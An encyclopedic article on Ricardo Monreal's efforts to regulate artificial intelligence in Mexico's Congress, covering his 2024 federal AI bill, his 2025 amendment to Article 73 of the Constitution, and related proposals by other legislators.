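# Ricardo Monreal's proposals to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico's Congress

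## Monreal and the first Mexican AI bills, to the end of 2023

Ricardo Monreal Ávila is a Mexican lawyer and politician who has proposed federal rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in both chambers of Mexico's Congress. As a senator, he filed a bill for a federal AI law in February 2024. A year later, as a deputy, he proposed a constitutional amendment that would give Congress the power to legislate on AI. He belongs to Morena, the left-wing party that has governed Mexico since 2018, and has led its members in the Senate and then in the Chamber of Deputies.

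Mexico had no AI law when Monreal filed the first of his proposals, though other legislators had already tried to write one. It was also unclear whether the Constitution allowed Congress to pass such a law, and the same doubt has applied to every Mexican AI bill since.

### Monreal's offices and the power of a coordinator

Monreal was governor of Zacatecas, a state in north-central Mexico, from September 1998 to September 2004. Morena chose him to lead its senators in July 2018. He stepped down in mid-2023 to compete for the party's presidential nomination, and the Mexican news site Vocero covered his visit to Aguascalientes, where he spoke about drought and farming. Claudia Sheinbaum won the nomination and later the presidency. Monreal resumed leading Morena's senators on 1 February 2024, according to López Miguel's *Monreal, alista diálogo, consenso, a reformas de AMLO* (2024). In September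 2024 he moved to the Chamber of Deputies to lead Morena's group there, a post he still held in November 2026, when Zócalo quoted him in *Monreal deja en manos de mayoría de Morena decisión sobre convocatoria*.

Such a leader is formally called a coordinator, and negotiates the agenda and speaks for the group. All the coordinators in a chamber sit on its Political Coordination Board, where their votes are weighted by the size of their groups. The board proposes the members of each committee and agrees which bills the chamber should take up first. Monreal presided over the Senate's board as Morena's leader there. The *Diario de los Debates* (2026), the official record of the Cámara de Diputados, lists him in January 2026 as president of the deputies' board.

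This is real influence over which bills move, but it has limits. Vocero reported that the Senate board under Monreal agreed to prioritize laws on cannabis, the circular economy, cybersecurity, and mobility and road safety. The mobility law took effect in May 2022, but Mexico still had no cannabis law at the end of 2023.

The bills differ partly because of the votes available to pass them. A newspaper column, *Ebrard a Monreal* (2024), contrasts the two chambers after the 2018 election. Morena's leader in the Chamber could count on 334 of the 500 deputies, enough for a two-thirds majority without the opposition. Monreal had no such majority in the Senate and had to negotiate for one whenever a reform required it.

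The other limit is the president's agenda. By November 2025 Morena and its allies had the votes to amend the Constitution, and Monreal Ávila (2025), in *Comentario*, counted changes to 44 of its articles in 14 months, along with 15 new laws. He credited Congress with approving the initiatives President Sheinbaum had sent. An initiative that a coordinator files on his own has to compete with hers for time.

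### How a Mexican bill becomes law

A bill begins as an initiative (*iniciativa*), the text as its sponsor files it. The chamber's presiding officers send it to one or more committees. A committee that wants the bill to advance approves a report (*dictamen*), often with heavily rewritten text, and the full chamber votes on that report. An initiative without a report does not normally reach a vote. Filing an initiative takes very little effort, so the number of AI initiatives in Congress is a poor guide to how close Mexico is to having an AI law.

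After the first chamber passes a bill, the second, acting as the reviewing chamber, takes it through the same stages and sends any changes back to the first. According to Enfoque's *Senado revisará a fondo iniciativas que envíen diputados* (2023), Monreal publicly promised in April 2023 that the Senate would review the deputies' bills properly and not simply approve them as received. Once Congress has passed the bill, the president publishes it in the official gazette or returns it with objections, which Congress can override by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

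A constitutional amendment requires approval from two thirds of the members present in each chamber and from a majority of the state legislatures, which in practice means 17 of 32, counting Mexico City's.

Congress can also choose between two kinds of statute. A federal law applies only within federal powers. A general law also divides duties among the federation, the states and the municipalities, and Congress can pass one only where the Constitution provides for that division. For example, Congress and the states amended the Constitution in December 2020 to let Congress pass a general law on mobility and road safety, which followed about a year and a half later. A general law on AI would likewise need a constitutional amendment first.

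### Why Article 73 matters

Article 73 of the Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, and Article 124 reserves to the states any powers the Constitution does not expressly grant to the federation. In *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, Flores Alcántara (2026) found no reference to AI in Article 73, including reforms published up to 2 June 2026. AI was still missing that August, when another Morena deputy filed an amendment to add it (Vanguardia, *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA*, 2026).

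A state could ask the Supreme Court to strike down a federal AI law as an intrusion on its own powers, and a company facing a fine could argue that Congress had no authority to impose it. If the subject belongs to the states, however, each can write its own AI law, and Flores Alcántara warns of 31 different definitions, with different authorities and penalties. Because a system built in one state can be used in all the others, these differences would be awkward for companies and would protect citizens unevenly. Flores Alcántara proposes a general law, supported by an express power in the Constitution.

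Congress can still regulate some uses of AI in the meantime. Financial services are on the list in Article 73, so Congress can set rules for a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The difficult cases are uses of AI in work that the states run, such as local policing or state hospitals, and laws that treat AI as a subject in its own right, whatever its use. The bills of 2023 dealt with this difficulty in three ways.

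### Monreal's promise of May 2022

Monreal had called for AI legislation before any of those bills existed. At a press conference in the northern industrial state of Nuevo León on 9 May 2022, he announced that the Senate planned to approve a package of information technology initiatives during the coming recess. Vocero reported that the package was to pass by consensus, that he described it as "very advanced", and that it covered digital justice and working from home, among other things. According to an article of 10 May reproduced in a press digest by CEDE (2022), a research centre at the Metropolitan Autonomous University, Monreal met Caintra, the state's industrial chamber, in Monterrey the previous day.

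After a meeting with business leaders, Monreal argued that Congress had to legislate at once on information technology, AI, cybersecurity, digital platforms and robotics, because these were challenges "that have already reached us". He told reporters that Congress needed to hear the business leaders' voice. It is not clear from Vocero's account whether the package itself contained anything on AI; the two topics that Monreal named as part of it were older and narrower. He did not describe a regulator, a class of risky systems or a penalty.

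The timing was also ambitious, because during a recess neither chamber can pass laws unless the Permanent Commission, a small body of deputies and senators that sits between sessions, calls an extraordinary session. Nearly a year later, in April 2023, Monreal was occupied mostly with appointments to the transparency institute, a reform of the electoral tribunal and a disputed clause on government contracts, according to Infobae's *Nombramientos del Inai, cabotaje, Ley Minera y demás pendientes en el Senado* (2023).

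### The field in 2023

Other legislators acted before Monreal. In April 2023 Congress set up the National Artificial Intelligence Alliance, a forum for advice and debate with no power to regulate. It was led by Alejandra Lagunes, a senator for the Green Party, an ally of Morena. The Alliance aimed to help Mexico profit from AI while limiting harms such as election disinformation and digital sexual harassment, according to Stabroek News' *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow*, which carried an interview with Lagunes in early 2024. She warned that "regulating based on fear can halt innovation", and said the Alliance would give a policy paper to whoever won the presidential election that June. Vocero reported that legislators and specialists at one of the Alliance's round tables, on innovation and industry, complained of both too little regulation and too little investment.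 They saw the lack of rules as a problem for companies as well as for people's rights.

The first bill, the *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica*, came from Ignacio Loyola Vera, a deputy for the conservative opposition party PAN, and appeared in the congressional gazette on 24 May 2023. Mendoza Becerril and Silva López (2024), in *Análisis de la propuesta de la Ley para la Regulación Ética*, call it the first proposal to deal with the use of AI in Mexico. Loyola Vera took its ethical framework from the recommendation on AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, which rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. He also complained that Mexico had lost time. It had published an AI strategy in 2018, and officials had boasted that it was among the first ten countries to do so, but the next government's digital strategy did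 not explicitly include AI.

Loyola Vera argued that the Constitution already gave Congress the power it needed. Clause XVII of Article 73 lets Congress legislate on "information and communications technologies", and Loyola Vera counted AI among them because it uses algorithms and mathematical models to process large amounts of data. This reading is possible but very broad. Almost all software processes data with algorithms, so the same clause would give Congress authority over nearly anything people do with a computer, including work that the states now control. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would support a federal law but would not by itself let Congress assign duties to states and municipalities.

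In September 2023, a group of senators took the opposite view and proposed amending Article 73 to give Congress power over AI, cybersecurity and "neurorights", meaning legal protection for the data that devices can read from a person's brain. MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023) names Eduardo Ramírez Aguilar of Morena, Xóchitl Gálvez of the PAN, Beatriz Paredes of the PRI and Emilio Álvarez Icaza of the independent Plural Group among the sponsors. They cited the effect of AI on jobs, including well-paid ones, and the spread of cybercrime. The mix of parties mattered because Morena could not reach two thirds of the Senate alone, but it was not enough to get Article 73 amended.

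The last initiative of the year, dated 27 November 2023, was the work of Gustavo Madero Muñoz, a senator in the Plural Group. Madero Muñoz, in *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, proposed a short law of 22 articles with five prohibitions:

- selling systems that use subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- exploiting the vulnerability of a group because of age or disability
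- developing or selling systems that discriminate
- identifying people in public places in real time by their biometric data, except to find victims or offenders or to protect national security
- altering images, sound, video or data with AI so as to pass them off as true

Madero's definition of AI and the first, second and fourth prohibitions closely follow the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. The fifth prohibition is broader than anything in the Commission's list of banned practices. It amounts to a ban on deepfakes, which are recordings made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

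The rest of the bill was more homegrown. Anyone using AI would have had to tell users that a result came from it, and the system would have had to disclose the sources of information behind each finished product. The second duty suits a search tool better than a chatbot, because a language model's answers do not usually come from a short list of documents. Madero Muñoz gave enforcement to the National Copyright Institute, which would have acted on complaints and allowed the accused developer or seller five working days to reply. Fines would have ranged from 100 to 2,000 of the official units Mexico uses to set penalties. At the 2023 value, the maximum was about 207,000 pesos (12,000 US dollars), a trivial sum for a large technology company. The European proposal allowed fines of up to 30 million euros or 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

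Madero's answer to the Article 73 problem was the most cautious of the three. He relied on clause XXXI, which lets Congress pass the laws needed to carry out powers that the Constitution grants elsewhere, and he limited the law's purpose to non-discrimination, personal data and intellectual property. Congress already legislated on copyright and personal data, so those parts of the bill had a fairly secure constitutional basis. The ban on biometric identification in public places was more open to challenge, because state and municipal police would have had to obey it too.

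None of these texts is Monreal's. Loyola Vera and Madero each signed as sole sponsor. MVS Noticias names four senators behind the amendment, and Monreal is not among them, but it gives them only as examples, so others may have signed. Mendoza Becerril and Silva López's count of AI bills also includes no Monreal initiative from 2023. Their count is incomplete, since it omits Madero's bill, but it does include the federal AI law of February 2024, the earliest AI bill known to be Monreal's.

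## The February 2024 bill for a federal AI law

Monreal's own AI bill, the *Ley Federal que Regula la Inteligencia Artificial* (Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence), was much stricter than the bills of 2023. Companies would have needed permission from the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT) before offering any AI system in Mexico. They would also have needed copyright holders' consent to train language models on their work. A company that broke the law could have been fined up to 10 percent of its annual income.

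Sources give different dates for when Monreal filed the bill. *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico* (Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, 2024), a note from the law firm Basham, gives 27 February. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition of goods and services*, gives 28 February. *Mexico Artificial Intelligence* (García Giorgana, Careaga and colleagues, 2024), a guide by the law firm Galicia Abogados, gives 2 April, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) also puts the bill in April.

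The text was public by 5 March, the date of the Basham note. Monreal may have released it in late February and presented it formally in April. Plaza de Armas' *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo*, a first-person column that appears to be his and dates from late March at the earliest, would fit that sequence. Its writer had made a proposed AI law public and was inviting comments to improve it. Only the Senate gazette could settle the date. The account below relies on summaries by lawyers and policy researchers, not on the gazette text, and these summaries leave some of the bill's wording unclear.

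### The European model

Monreal's main model was the European Union's AI Act. EU negotiators had agreed on its content in December 2023, but the European Parliament did not approve it until 13 March 2024, and the member states' governments followed in May. García Giorgana and colleagues call Monreal's bill a shorter version of the European regulation. Athié Cervantes and colleagues also see a strong influence from an AI bill then before Chile's Congress, but do not say what Monreal took from it. The EU has since changed the Act through a 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, listed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

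The bill's reach over foreign companies closely matches the European text. It would have applied to providers abroad that offered AI services in Mexico or whose systems produced information used in Mexico. The second test could cover a Spanish company whose AI system writes instruction manuals, if a factory in Puebla uses one of the manuals. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* finds a similar reach in the Chilean bill, so Monreal could have taken it from either text.

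A law without this reach would have missed most of the market, because the largest AI developers are outside Mexico. But fining them could be hard to enforce. García Giorgana and colleagues point out that any AI case against an offshore developer needs international cooperation even to notify the company. A developer with no staff or property in Mexico might also not pay.

The bill's definition of AI, as quoted by García Giorgana and colleagues, is much broader than the EU's, though they consider the two very similar. It covers computer programs capable of "calculations, operations, research or reasoning comparable to those performed by the human mind". Read literally, this includes spreadsheets, which do calculations comparable to a person's. The EU definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which excludes ordinary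 software that follows fixed rules. The breadth of Monreal's definition matters more than it would in a law that restricted only a few dangerous uses, because he attached a duty to every AI system.

### Three risk tiers

The bill sorted AI systems into three risk tiers by the harm they could do: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. Guides to the EU act usually describe four tiers, the bottom two of which, "limited" and "minimal", Monreal merged. Under the EU act, chatbots typically belong to the limited tier, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and spam filters belong to the minimal tier, which the act does not regulate.

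According to Digital Policy Alert, the unacceptable tier contained systems capable of causing severe physical or psychological harm, and systems that use biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, to identify people without their consent. The bill would have banned the sale, distribution and use of these systems.

The EU also bans specific AI practices outright. The European Commission says these include using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions or sexual orientation, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with limited exceptions. Monreal's categories are much broader, at least as Digital Policy Alert summarizes them. For example, software that sets the dose on an insulin pump can cause severe physical harm if it fails. The EU treats such software as high-risk and allows it with safeguards, but Monreal's wording would ban it, which he almost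 certainly did not intend.

The biometric ban has a similar problem. It could have stopped investigators from using AI to match a fingerprint from a crime scene, because suspects rarely agree to let the police identify them. Madero's November 2023 bill made an exception for finding victims and offenders. The summaries of Monreal's bill do not mention such an exception, though the full text may contain one.

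Athié Cervantes and colleagues report that each of the other two tiers had its own rules, but they don't list the systems or the rules. In the EU, the high-risk tier includes AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and its providers must manage risks, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. Monreal's high-risk tier was probably similar, given the bill's origins. A Mexican company selling software to screen job applicants would have needed the exact list of systems and rules to know its duties.

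### Permission from the IFT

The bill's largest departure from European law was prior authorization, meaning a regulator's permission to offer an AI system. Athié Cervantes and colleagues say that every provider would have needed it from the IFT, even for a free service. The EU act has no such general requirement. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, outside bodies check some of the others, and a chatbot can go on sale without approval. Monreal may have taken the requirement from the Chilean bill or come up with it himself.

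There is a reasonable case for a licence. Governments require approval for new medicines to find dangers before people are exposed to them. For a country with little power over foreign companies, refusing permission may also be easier than collecting a fine afterwards. Including free services also made sense, because a free chatbot can do as much harm as a paid one and the best-known chatbots already had free versions.

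Requiring a licence for every AI system defeats the purpose of risk tiers, which is to let the regulator leave harmless systems alone and focus on the rest. The IFT would have had to process applications even for spam filters. The broad definition of AI would have made this worse, as would companies' frequent system updates, often every few weeks. It is unclear from the summaries whether an update needed a new authorization or how long the IFT could take to decide. Large companies could have afforded to wait or launched in Mexico last, while a small Mexican company with one product might have had no income in the meantime.

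García Giorgana and colleagues report that the telecommunications regulator, the IFT, is seen as the natural regulator for AI because of its technical knowledge. It also had constitutional autonomy from the president. But its experience was with networks, spectrum and competition, and it had no particular expertise in judging a medical diagnosis or a hiring test. The choice was also politically odd, because President López Obrador had proposed abolishing the IFT on 5 February, about three weeks before Monreal published the bill. As Morena's leader in the Senate, Monreal was responsible for getting the president's proposals passed there, including the one that would close the regulator his own bill depended on.

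The bill would also have created a National Artificial Intelligence Commission, made up of scientists, to advise the IFT. The commission could have supplied some of the missing expertise, but the IFT would still have made the decisions. Loyola Vera's 2023 bill had a comparable body, an ethics council, according to *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a public affairs consultancy's comparison of European and Mexican law.

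### Copyright and training data

The intellectual property rules are the best documented part of the bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including copyright protection regulation* summarizes three articles. Article 18 would have required anyone registering a work to declare whether AI had generated all or part of it. Copyright in Mexico doesn't depend on registration, so the requirement would have applied only to people who chose to register.

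Article 21 would have required developers and providers of systems that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to get consent from the owners of the rights to their training data, and an agreement on its use. Under EU law, by contrast, a developer may generally copy works that are lawfully accessible online in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs.

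Under Article 22, if the two sides reached no agreement within 90 days, the developer or provider could ask the IFT to mediate and decide, which it had 120 days to do. The IFT already used a similar procedure when telephone companies could not agree on terms for connecting their networks. In copyright disputes, the procedure could have weakened the consent that Article 21 required. If the IFT could impose terms on a newspaper that had refused a deal, the newspaper would have had only a right to be paid. Digital Policy Alert's summary does not make clear whether the IFT had that power.

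The bill required the IFT to consider international best practices in these decisions, but they would have offered little guidance in early 2024 because countries' rules differed. Japan allowed most training without permission, the EU let copyright holders opt out, and American courts had not yet decided whether training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful.

The procedure also works only if a developer knows whom to negotiate with. A developer can identify the owner of a newspaper archive or a publisher's catalogue, but a large language model is trained on text by millions of people, many of them anonymous, and the developer cannot open a 90-day negotiation with people it cannot identify. Read literally, Article 21 would have made it illegal to offer any of the leading chatbots in Mexico.

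### What a free chatbot would have faced

Suppose a company in California wants to offer a free chatbot in Mexico. It has no Mexican office and earns 500 million pesos a year worldwide, about 29 million US dollars at the February 2024 exchange rate. The bill applies to the company because it serves users in Mexico.

Before launch, the company has to make sure that the chatbot does not belong to the unacceptable tier. It can switch off any feature that recognizes faces or voices. It is harder to show that the chatbot cannot cause severe psychological harm, because some users will talk to it about suicide. The company also needs agreements with the owners of its training data. If a publisher refuses, 90 days of negotiation and 120 days at the IFT add up to about seven months. Finally, the company needs the IFT's authorization, even if the chatbot is free.

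If the company launches without permission, the maximum fine is 50 million pesos (about 2.9 million dollars), or 10 percent of its 500 million pesos in income. This assumes that the law counts worldwide income. Athié Cervantes and colleagues write only of the offender's "annual income". If that meant income earned in Mexico, a company whose only product there was free would have had no income on which to base a fine.

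The EU act avoids this ambiguity by referring to worldwide turnover. For banned systems, as Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) explains, the maximum is 35 million euros or 7 percent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is higher, although small and medium-sized companies can pay the lower amount. Monreal's 10 percent sounds harsher, but the comparison depends on the size of the company:

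| Company | EU maximum for a banned system | Maximum under Monreal's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 500 million pesos, counts as small or medium-sized | 35 million pesos | 50 million pesos |
| Earns 500 million pesos, does not count as small or medium-sized | about 650 million pesos | 50 million pesos |
| Earns 1 billion euros | 70 million euros | 100 million euros |

For companies that are not small or medium-sized, Monreal's maximum fine is higher than the EU's once annual income exceeds 350 million euros, the point at which 10 percent equals 35 million euros. The largest AI companies had incomes well above that. The EU also reserves its highest fines for banned practices. A chatbot provider that fails to tell users they are talking to a machine faces a lower maximum of 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover. Athié Cervantes and colleagues describe Monreal's 10 percent as the maximum for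 breaking the law in general.

### Reception and Monreal's case for the bill

Published reactions to the bill itself seem to have come mostly from law firms and consultants. Athié Cervantes and colleagues warned that a system of authorizations and fines could significantly affect the development and sale of AI in Mexico. García Giorgana and colleagues counted more than 35 other AI bills in Congress, mainly on side issues such as crimes, and saw this one as more ambitious than most of them. They went too far in calling it the only one about AI as such, since Loyola Vera and Madero had also written general AI laws.

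The most developed alternative came from within the governing coalition. On 15 May 2024 Alejandra Lagunes, the Green senator who led the National Artificial Intelligence Alliance, presented a national AI agenda for 2024 to 2030 in the Senate. García Giorgana and colleagues describe its recommendations in detail. Like Monreal's bill, the agenda based rules on risk, but it proposed introducing them gradually and left room for industry to regulate itself or share the task with the state. It recommended sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. It also proposed strengthening the existing regulators for data protection, consumers, competition, copyright and elections, with an AI office in a new National Digital Agency to coordinate the government's work. A data protection regulator would probably be better than the IFT at judging a face recognition system,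 though companies might then have to answer to several authorities.

Other comments from the period concern AI regulation in general. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* notes complaints that the EU act is expensive for startups and leaves too much detail to later rules. Both complaints would apply more strongly to Monreal's bill, which was shorter and added a licence. At a Senate forum on AI that Vocero covered, Manuel Pliego of Microsoft México said that AI would help Mexico catch up with other countries, and Isaac Alcalá of the federal competition commission called for technical cooperation on training between government, universities and industry. Their remarks give little indication of whether either would have accepted an IFT licence. In August 2024, when the Senate that had received Monreal's bill was about to disband, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) issued national policy recommendations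 on AI and human rights. The group included experts the Mexican government had nominated to an international AI partnership.

The Plaza de Armas column, if it is Monreal's, gives his reasons. It argues that ChatGPT's arrival in 2022 made regulation more urgent because it put AI on people's phones and exposed them to risks to their privacy, democracy and security. It says that technology changes much faster than the law, and that the state's task is to create the legal mechanisms that let AI contribute to development. The column cites a resolution that the United Nations General Assembly had just passed unanimously, and suggests that AI could help bring electricity and drinking water to places without them. It calls the EU's law imperfect but an important advance.

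This is a good answer to people who think AI needs no rules, but it does not address the bill's unusual features. The column praises the EU for restricting surveillance in public places and requiring warnings on AI-generated content, but a government can do both without licensing every system. The column also does not explain why Mexico, with far fewer regulators and a smaller market than the EU, should demand more from companies before they launch. The invitation to send comments suggests that Monreal expected to revise the text.

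### What happened to the bill

The revision did not happen. García Giorgana and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that Congress had not discussed the bill because of the presidential election. There is no sign of a committee report or a vote in either chamber. The Senate's ordinary session ended on 30 April, two months after Monreal published the text and four weeks after the later of the two filing dates. The general election followed on 2 June, and the legislature's term ended on 31 August.

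The calendar explains much of this, but probably not all. As Morena's coordinator, Monreal was better placed than almost any other senator to get a hearing for his bill. But that spring he also had to manage the president's package of constitutional reforms, which did not include a 10 percent fine on technology companies.

None of the five notable AI bills that *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* lists from the 2021–2024 legislature became law, including those of Monreal, Loyola Vera and Madero. Researchers at Mexico's National University counted 58 bills dealing wholly or partly with AI between 2020 and July 2024, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), which described them as still under analysis. The guide suggests that a reorganization of the federal government may have delayed them. That could explain delays after President Sheinbaum took office in October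 2024, but not the inaction in the preceding months.

The Senate never rejected Monreal's bill, and Digital Policy Alert still lists it as under deliberation. Inside Global Tech's *New Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Mexico* reported in March 2025 that Mexico still had no general legal framework for AI and that Monreal, by then a deputy, was trying to change the Constitution.

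## The 2025 attempt to give Congress power over AI

On 19 February 2025 Monreal proposed an amendment that would have added "inteligencia artificial" to clause XVII of Article 73 of the Mexican Constitution, alongside information technologies, broadcasting, the internet and the post. The text, in Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Anexo II-1* (2025), contains no risk tiers, licences or fines, which Monreal left to a later law.

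Two further articles would have given Congress 90 days from the amendment's entry into force to bring existing laws into line, and 180 days to pass a general law on the use of AI. The order is odd, because the changes to other laws were due three months before the law that would contain the rules. The deadlines were also tight. If the amendment had appeared in the official gazette on 1 July 2025, the general law would have been due by 29 December, and Congress would have been in ordinary session for only three and a half of those six months. But Congress faces few consequences for missing such deadlines. A 2012 amendment gave it 360 days to pass a general water law, but Congress did not pass one until December 2025.

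Proposing a constitutional amendment suited Monreal's new job. As coordinator of Morena's deputies, he led a chamber where the governing coalition held two thirds of the seats, a majority he had lacked in the Senate. He may also have had doubts about his 2024 bill before he left the Senate. Several footnotes in the amendment's legal argument have access dates of 5 to 7 August 2024, so he or his staff were probably working on the constitutional question while he was still a senator.

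### The end of the IFT

Monreal could not have refiled the 2024 bill unchanged, because Congress had since voted to close the regulator meant to enforce it. López Obrador's reform, proposed in February 2024, abolished seven regulators and oversight bodies, including the IFT, the competition commission and the transparency institute. Both chambers passed it in November 2024, the state legislatures then approved it, and it was published in the official gazette on 20 December. The government said the reform would save money and end duplication. Critics objected that it moved independent regulators' work under the president's control.

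Monreal led the majority that passed the reform in the Chamber of Deputies. Nine months earlier he had wanted the IFT to license every AI system in Mexico.

The IFT stayed open until its successors were ready. Under a July 2025 telecommunications law, the federal Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications sets policy, and a new Telecommunications Regulatory Commission within it does most of the regulating. The commission took over in October 2025. Competition cases went to a new antimonopoly commission.

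None of these bodies has the constitutional autonomy that the IFT had. If Congress revived the 2024 bill and put the new telecommunications commission in charge of licences, a body within the president's administration would decide which chatbots could operate in Mexico. Monreal's amendment does not designate a regulator, but it names the digital agency and the science ministry as the offices legislators should consult about the general law.

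### Monreal's case for amending the Constitution first

Much of the initiative is about economic growth. Monreal cites the consultancy PwC's estimate that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and argues that a clear legal basis would help Mexico develop its own technology and depend less on foreign products. He also mentions discrimination by algorithms, threats to privacy and job losses, and promises open dialogue with specialists and the public. His survey of other countries was out of date. It describes the European Commission's 2021 proposal but does not mention that the AI Act had since become law or that its first bans had taken effect 17 days before he filed.

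The legal argument starts from the principle that public authorities may do only what the law empowers them to do. Monreal applies this to Congress and finds no clause of Article 73 that names AI. He then considers three clauses that come close:

- Clause X covers commerce, so in his view it would support rules only on buying and selling AI.
- Clause XVII covers information technologies, but he considers AI a broader subject.
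- Clause XXIX-F covers science, technology and innovation, but he reads it as mainly about investment, technology transfer and research, and as tied to the national science system.

He concludes that opponents could challenge an AI law passed under the present text, either directly in the Supreme Court or through an *amparo*, a suit by a person or company whose rights a law or official act has violated.

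### Whether Congress needed the new words

The risk of a lawsuit is real, but Monreal's reading of clause XVII is weak. He defines information technology as the creation, storage and transmission of information using software and hardware. He defines AI as a branch of computing that builds systems to learn from data, process language and recognize patterns. The first definition comes from a university's website and the second from the website of Repsol, a Spanish oil company. By these definitions, a chatbot is software that processes information, so clause XVII already covers it. Loyola Vera (2023) had already read the clause that way.

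The Chamber's staff also saw less of an obstacle than Monreal did. Ten weeks after his amendment, they considered another Morena AI bill in the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2025), a form they complete for each initiative. They found Congress's authority in clause XXIX-F, which Monreal had called insufficient, and in clause XXXII, the catch-all power to pass necessary laws. This is only weak evidence against Monreal's view, since the form gives no reasoning and does not bind a court.

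A better argument for the amendment is that an express power over AI would give Congress a stronger claim to regulate AI in services that the states run, such as diagnostic software in state hospitals. A state could still argue that hospitals are its own responsibility.

Monreal wanted a general law, but clause XVII does not provide for dividing duties with the states and municipalities, and the two words he proposed would not have changed that. The deadline for a general law would have helped to show the amendment's purpose, but a temporary article is a poor place to settle the powers of each level of government. In May 2024, a deputy from the PRD, a left-wing party, had proposed an amendment that addressed this. According to the Cámara de Diputados, it would have allowed AI laws that set the basis on which each level of government acts.

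The 2024 bill probably needed the amendment less than a general law would. Its licence applied to companies offering AI systems, and clause X already lets Congress legislate on commerce throughout the country. Madero Muñoz had also cited clause X for his 2023 bill. Copyright was a federal matter too. The ban on biometric identification was more open to legal challenge, as Madero's had been. For most of the bill, the amendment would have been a precaution against a lawsuit. By Monreal's reasoning in 2025, however, the whole 2024 bill was at risk of being struck down.

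### Parallel amendments

The Cámara de Diputados sent Monreal's amendment to its Constitutional Affairs Committee. It was one of a growing number of AI proposals. A search for "inteligencia artificial" in the Interior Ministry's legislative database on 21 May 2025 returned 105 federal initiatives filed since September 2018. Legislators had filed 41 of them in the eight and a half months since the new Congress began, roughly triple the pace of the previous three years, when they filed 55.

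Of the 105 initiatives, committees had rejected 56, a sponsor had withdrawn one, and two had no text available. Two reviewers screened the remaining 46 and kept the 40 that actually dealt with AI, or 38 without duplicates. None of the 38 had passed. The largest group, at 37 percent, concerned justice and crime. All four general-purpose bills dated from October 2024 or later, which suggests that the Senate had by then closed the file on Monreal's 2024 bill.

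Nine of the 38 proposals, all dated between 6 February and 30 April 2025, would have given Congress power over AI. Four came from Morena, three from the PAN, and one each from the PRI and Morena's ally the PT. Seven had very similar wording. Monreal's was the second. The first, from the PAN, would also have created a national agency for AI and cybersecurity. These figures leave out earlier amendments that committees had rejected, so they understate how often legislators had tried.

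The amendments kept coming after the search:

| Date | Sponsor | Change to Article 73 | Deadline for legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | Ricardo Monreal, Morena | Adds AI to clause XVII | 90 days for existing laws, 180 days for a general law |
| 6 August 2025 | Eruviel Ávila, Green Party, with co-signers from four other parties | Adds the "development and use" of AI to clause XVII | One year |
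| 26 November 2025 | Ivonne Ortega, Movimiento Ciudadano | Same words as Monreal's | 180 days for a general law |
| 3 March 2026 | Legislature of Nuevo León | Adds general laws on AI and cybersecurity to clause XXI | None |

Ávila's proposal was by far the most ambitious. According to the Cámara de Diputados, it would have changed nine articles of the Constitution and had co-signers from Morena, the PT, the PRI and Movimiento Ciudadano, an opposition party. The amendment would have obliged the state to guarantee access to AI, as it does for the internet, and allowed the authorities to use AI to prevent and investigate crimes. It named the "use" of AI, so it dealt with the problem of the state hospital more directly than Monreal's did. But it would also have put a definition of AI into the Constitution, so updating the definition would have taken another amendment.

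Ortega's amendment went back to Monreal's wording. Monreal's amendment had not passed, but a reader could easily conclude that it had, because the comparison of old and new text that the Cámara de Diputados prepared for Ortega's amendment mistakenly shows AI as already part of clause XVII.

In its proposal, Nuevo León asked Congress to take on a subject that the states might otherwise claim. According to the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2026), the proposal expressly mentions general laws, which avoids the gap in Monreal's wording. Its placement in clause XXI is strange, though, because that clause otherwise deals with criminal law.

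### Gabriela Jiménez's bill and others that did not wait

Some of Monreal's colleagues proposed an AI law without first amending the constitution. On 30 April 2025 Gabriela Jiménez, the deputy coordinator of Morena's group, filed a bill for a complete federal AI law with 31 co-signers. Monreal is not on the list of signers in Diario de los Debates' *Apéndice XI* (2025). The list does include Ávila, who proposed his constitutional amendment three months later, and Leonel Godoy, who chaired the committee where Monreal's amendment was pending.

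Jiménez's bill sorts AI systems into four risk classes, as the EU act is usually said to do. It is less strict with harmless systems than Monreal's 2024 bill, and sets no special conditions for spam filters or basic personal assistants. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, medicine or the courts, must undergo assessments and have human supervision. The bill prohibits, among other things, social scoring and conducting mass biometric surveillance without a judge's permission. It also applies to anyone abroad whose AI system affects Mexicans.

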